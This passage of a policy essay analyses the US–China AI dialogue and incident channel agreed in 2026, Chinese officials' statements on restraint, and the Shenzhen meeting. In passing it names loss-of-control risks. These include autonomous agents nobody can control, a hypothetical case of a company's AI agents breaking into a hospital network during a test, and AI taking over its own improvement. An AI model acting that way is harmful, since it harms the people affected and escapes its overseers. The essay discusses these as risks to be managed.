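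The two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet and adds that, by the American account, both sides agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He uses the term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't imply that the two governments agreed to discuss systems smarter than humans.

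China's account of the name was different. A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the wording Washington had adopted, according to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Washington and Beijing cooperate to deal with AI incidents"), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The statement was polite but did not promise to use the term. On 28 September Guo referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

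In the same remarks, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His tone had changed markedly since his reply two weeks earlier, but he was also answering a different question. The earlier one was about an American executive who wanted to keep China behind, and this one was about an agreement Xi had just made. Guo's mention of the UN matters more than the change of tone, because Beijing was willing to talk with Washington alone but did not want the developing countries it had gathered in WAICO to think the two powers would write the rules without them.

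The number of meetings is uncertain. The Americans promised the "next" exchange by November, but Yeni Şafak calls the November talks the first. The Americans may have counted the meeting before the summit as the first.

Trump described the talks to reporters in less friendly terms. According to Al Bayan, he said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that it would stay ahead. In this account, China is the country trying to contain its rival. If Xi did ask for a halt in private, he went well beyond anything Chinese officials have said in public. But Trump gave no details, and he said in the same remarks that the leaders had spent little time on the subject. He also had a political reason to make a slowdown sound like a Chinese demand, since he was resisting calls for one at home.

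### What the dialogue and the channel can do

Bessent suggested topics for the dialogue, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to criminals or terrorists. Both governments want to prevent both, and neither would have to slow its developers to discuss them. The dialogue is therefore clearly risk management.

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. It gave each government a way to explain itself before the other assumed the worst, though it didn't limit any weapons. An AI channel could do the same if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test and Chinese officials mistook it for an attack by the US government.

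Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Joining commits a government to almost nothing if it can choose what to report. But if it must report every serious loss of control within a day, it will sometimes have to admit that one of its own companies has built something dangerous, and give a rival information about what that company can do. China would then have accepted a real burden, though still not a limit on development.

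### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global rules for AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi had said much the same about human control in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, but by November he still had not named any model or activity that anyone should limit.

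Bessent has also described an understanding between the two countries about AI in military decisions, but his is an American official's account. The dispute over "super intelligence" shows that one government can easily announce as agreed something the other has only respected, so the understanding would count as a Chinese commitment only if a Chinese ministry or the state news agency Xinhua stated it in matching terms. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer because both governments published it.

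The Commerce Department's rule on renting chips abroad also took effect on 19 November. It partly met Amodei's September request for a limit on remote access. Beijing had suspended nuclear arms talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it does not appear to have suspended the AI dialogue over the chip rule. Chinese leaders may see the dialogue as useful to China in its own right, or they may have had more to lose that week because Xi was the host.

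### Where the responses fall on the scale

| Date in 2026 | Who | On a slowdown | On denial measures | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Xi, at the Beijing summit | Not part of the agreement | Not part of the agreement | Accepting risk talks |
| 30 August | Account affiliated with CCTV | Silent | Silent | Accepting risk talks, if American companies face equal rules |
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | Rejects one that excludes China | Rejects | Rejecting limits |
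| 12–13 September | Chen Yixin | Silent | Accuses others of hindering innovation | None: he names a danger but not as a subject for talks |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | No direct answer | No direct answer | None |
| 16 September | Trade experts | Call it insincere | Call American policy protectionist | Rejecting limits |
| Undated | Liu Chong | Wants shared terms for when to slow or halt | Not part of the proposal | Between risk talks and conditional limits |
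| 24–28 September | Xi and Guo | Silent | Silent | Accepting risk talks |
| 19 November | Xi, in Shenzhen | Silent | Silent | Accepting risk talks |

Officials' statements mostly fit the second step, and commentators' statements mostly fit the first. No official reached the third step, which requires naming a cap that China would join and what it would want in return. The two entries on the first step are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests for that step concern what officials say. The entries came from a newspaper and a trade expert, who can't rule out a cap on the government's behalf.

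Xi accepted risk talks in May, before the essay, and his position was the same in Shenzhen. The harsh words in mid-September came from different people and were about a different proposal, so the table doesn't show China becoming more open to restraint from September to November.

### Did the cooperative words cost anything?

A sceptic would say that Xi can safely praise cooperation because Washington won't respond by asking him to shut down a Chinese training run. The American record in 2026 gives this objection a lot of support. In September, Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and then called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. After the summit, Trump said that the United States would not put on the brakes,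 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasted Xi's "more measured tone" in Washington with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI. This coverage also helped Xi, who wants the developing world to see China as the responsible power.

But if Beijing risked nothing by proposing limits on AI, it should have proposed more of them. In 1963 China responded to the test ban by proposing total nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers were sure to refuse. Xi could have done the same in Shenzhen in 2026 by proposing a halt to frontier AI training, letting Trump reject it, and taking the credit, but he did not. Perhaps he feared that Trump, who changes his mind often, might say yes, or that a future American president would quote the offer back to him. He may also have worried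 about how Chinese companies and investors would react. Any of these reasons would mean that Chinese leaders choose their words on AI limits with some care and don't currently want a cap.

The objection also doesn't explain everything China has said about loss of control. TC260 described the danger in guidance written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, where it would do little to impress foreign audiences. Beijing also accepted human control over nuclear launches in 2024 at the American government's request. Xi's concern about control is therefore probably sincere, but his suggestion in 2026 that China would act on it together with Washington was easy for him to make.

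An American offer of restraint would be the real test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress passed such a law, it would bind American companies whether or not China agreed, and Beijing could no longer count on the United States to refuse limits. Chinese leaders would have to match the limit, use the time to catch up, or set conditions for joining. Amodei welcomed the incident channel but still wanted Washington to hold "the line on export controls", so Chinese leaders would probably start by asking for chips.

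Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Given what Trump said in Shenzhen, the United States was very unlikely to propose limits there. The incident channel could provide earlier evidence of whether China's attitude to restraint is changing. If a Chinese model does something dangerous that outsiders haven't noticed, and Beijing reports it to Washington, that will be the first time China has cooperated on AI to its own disadvantage.
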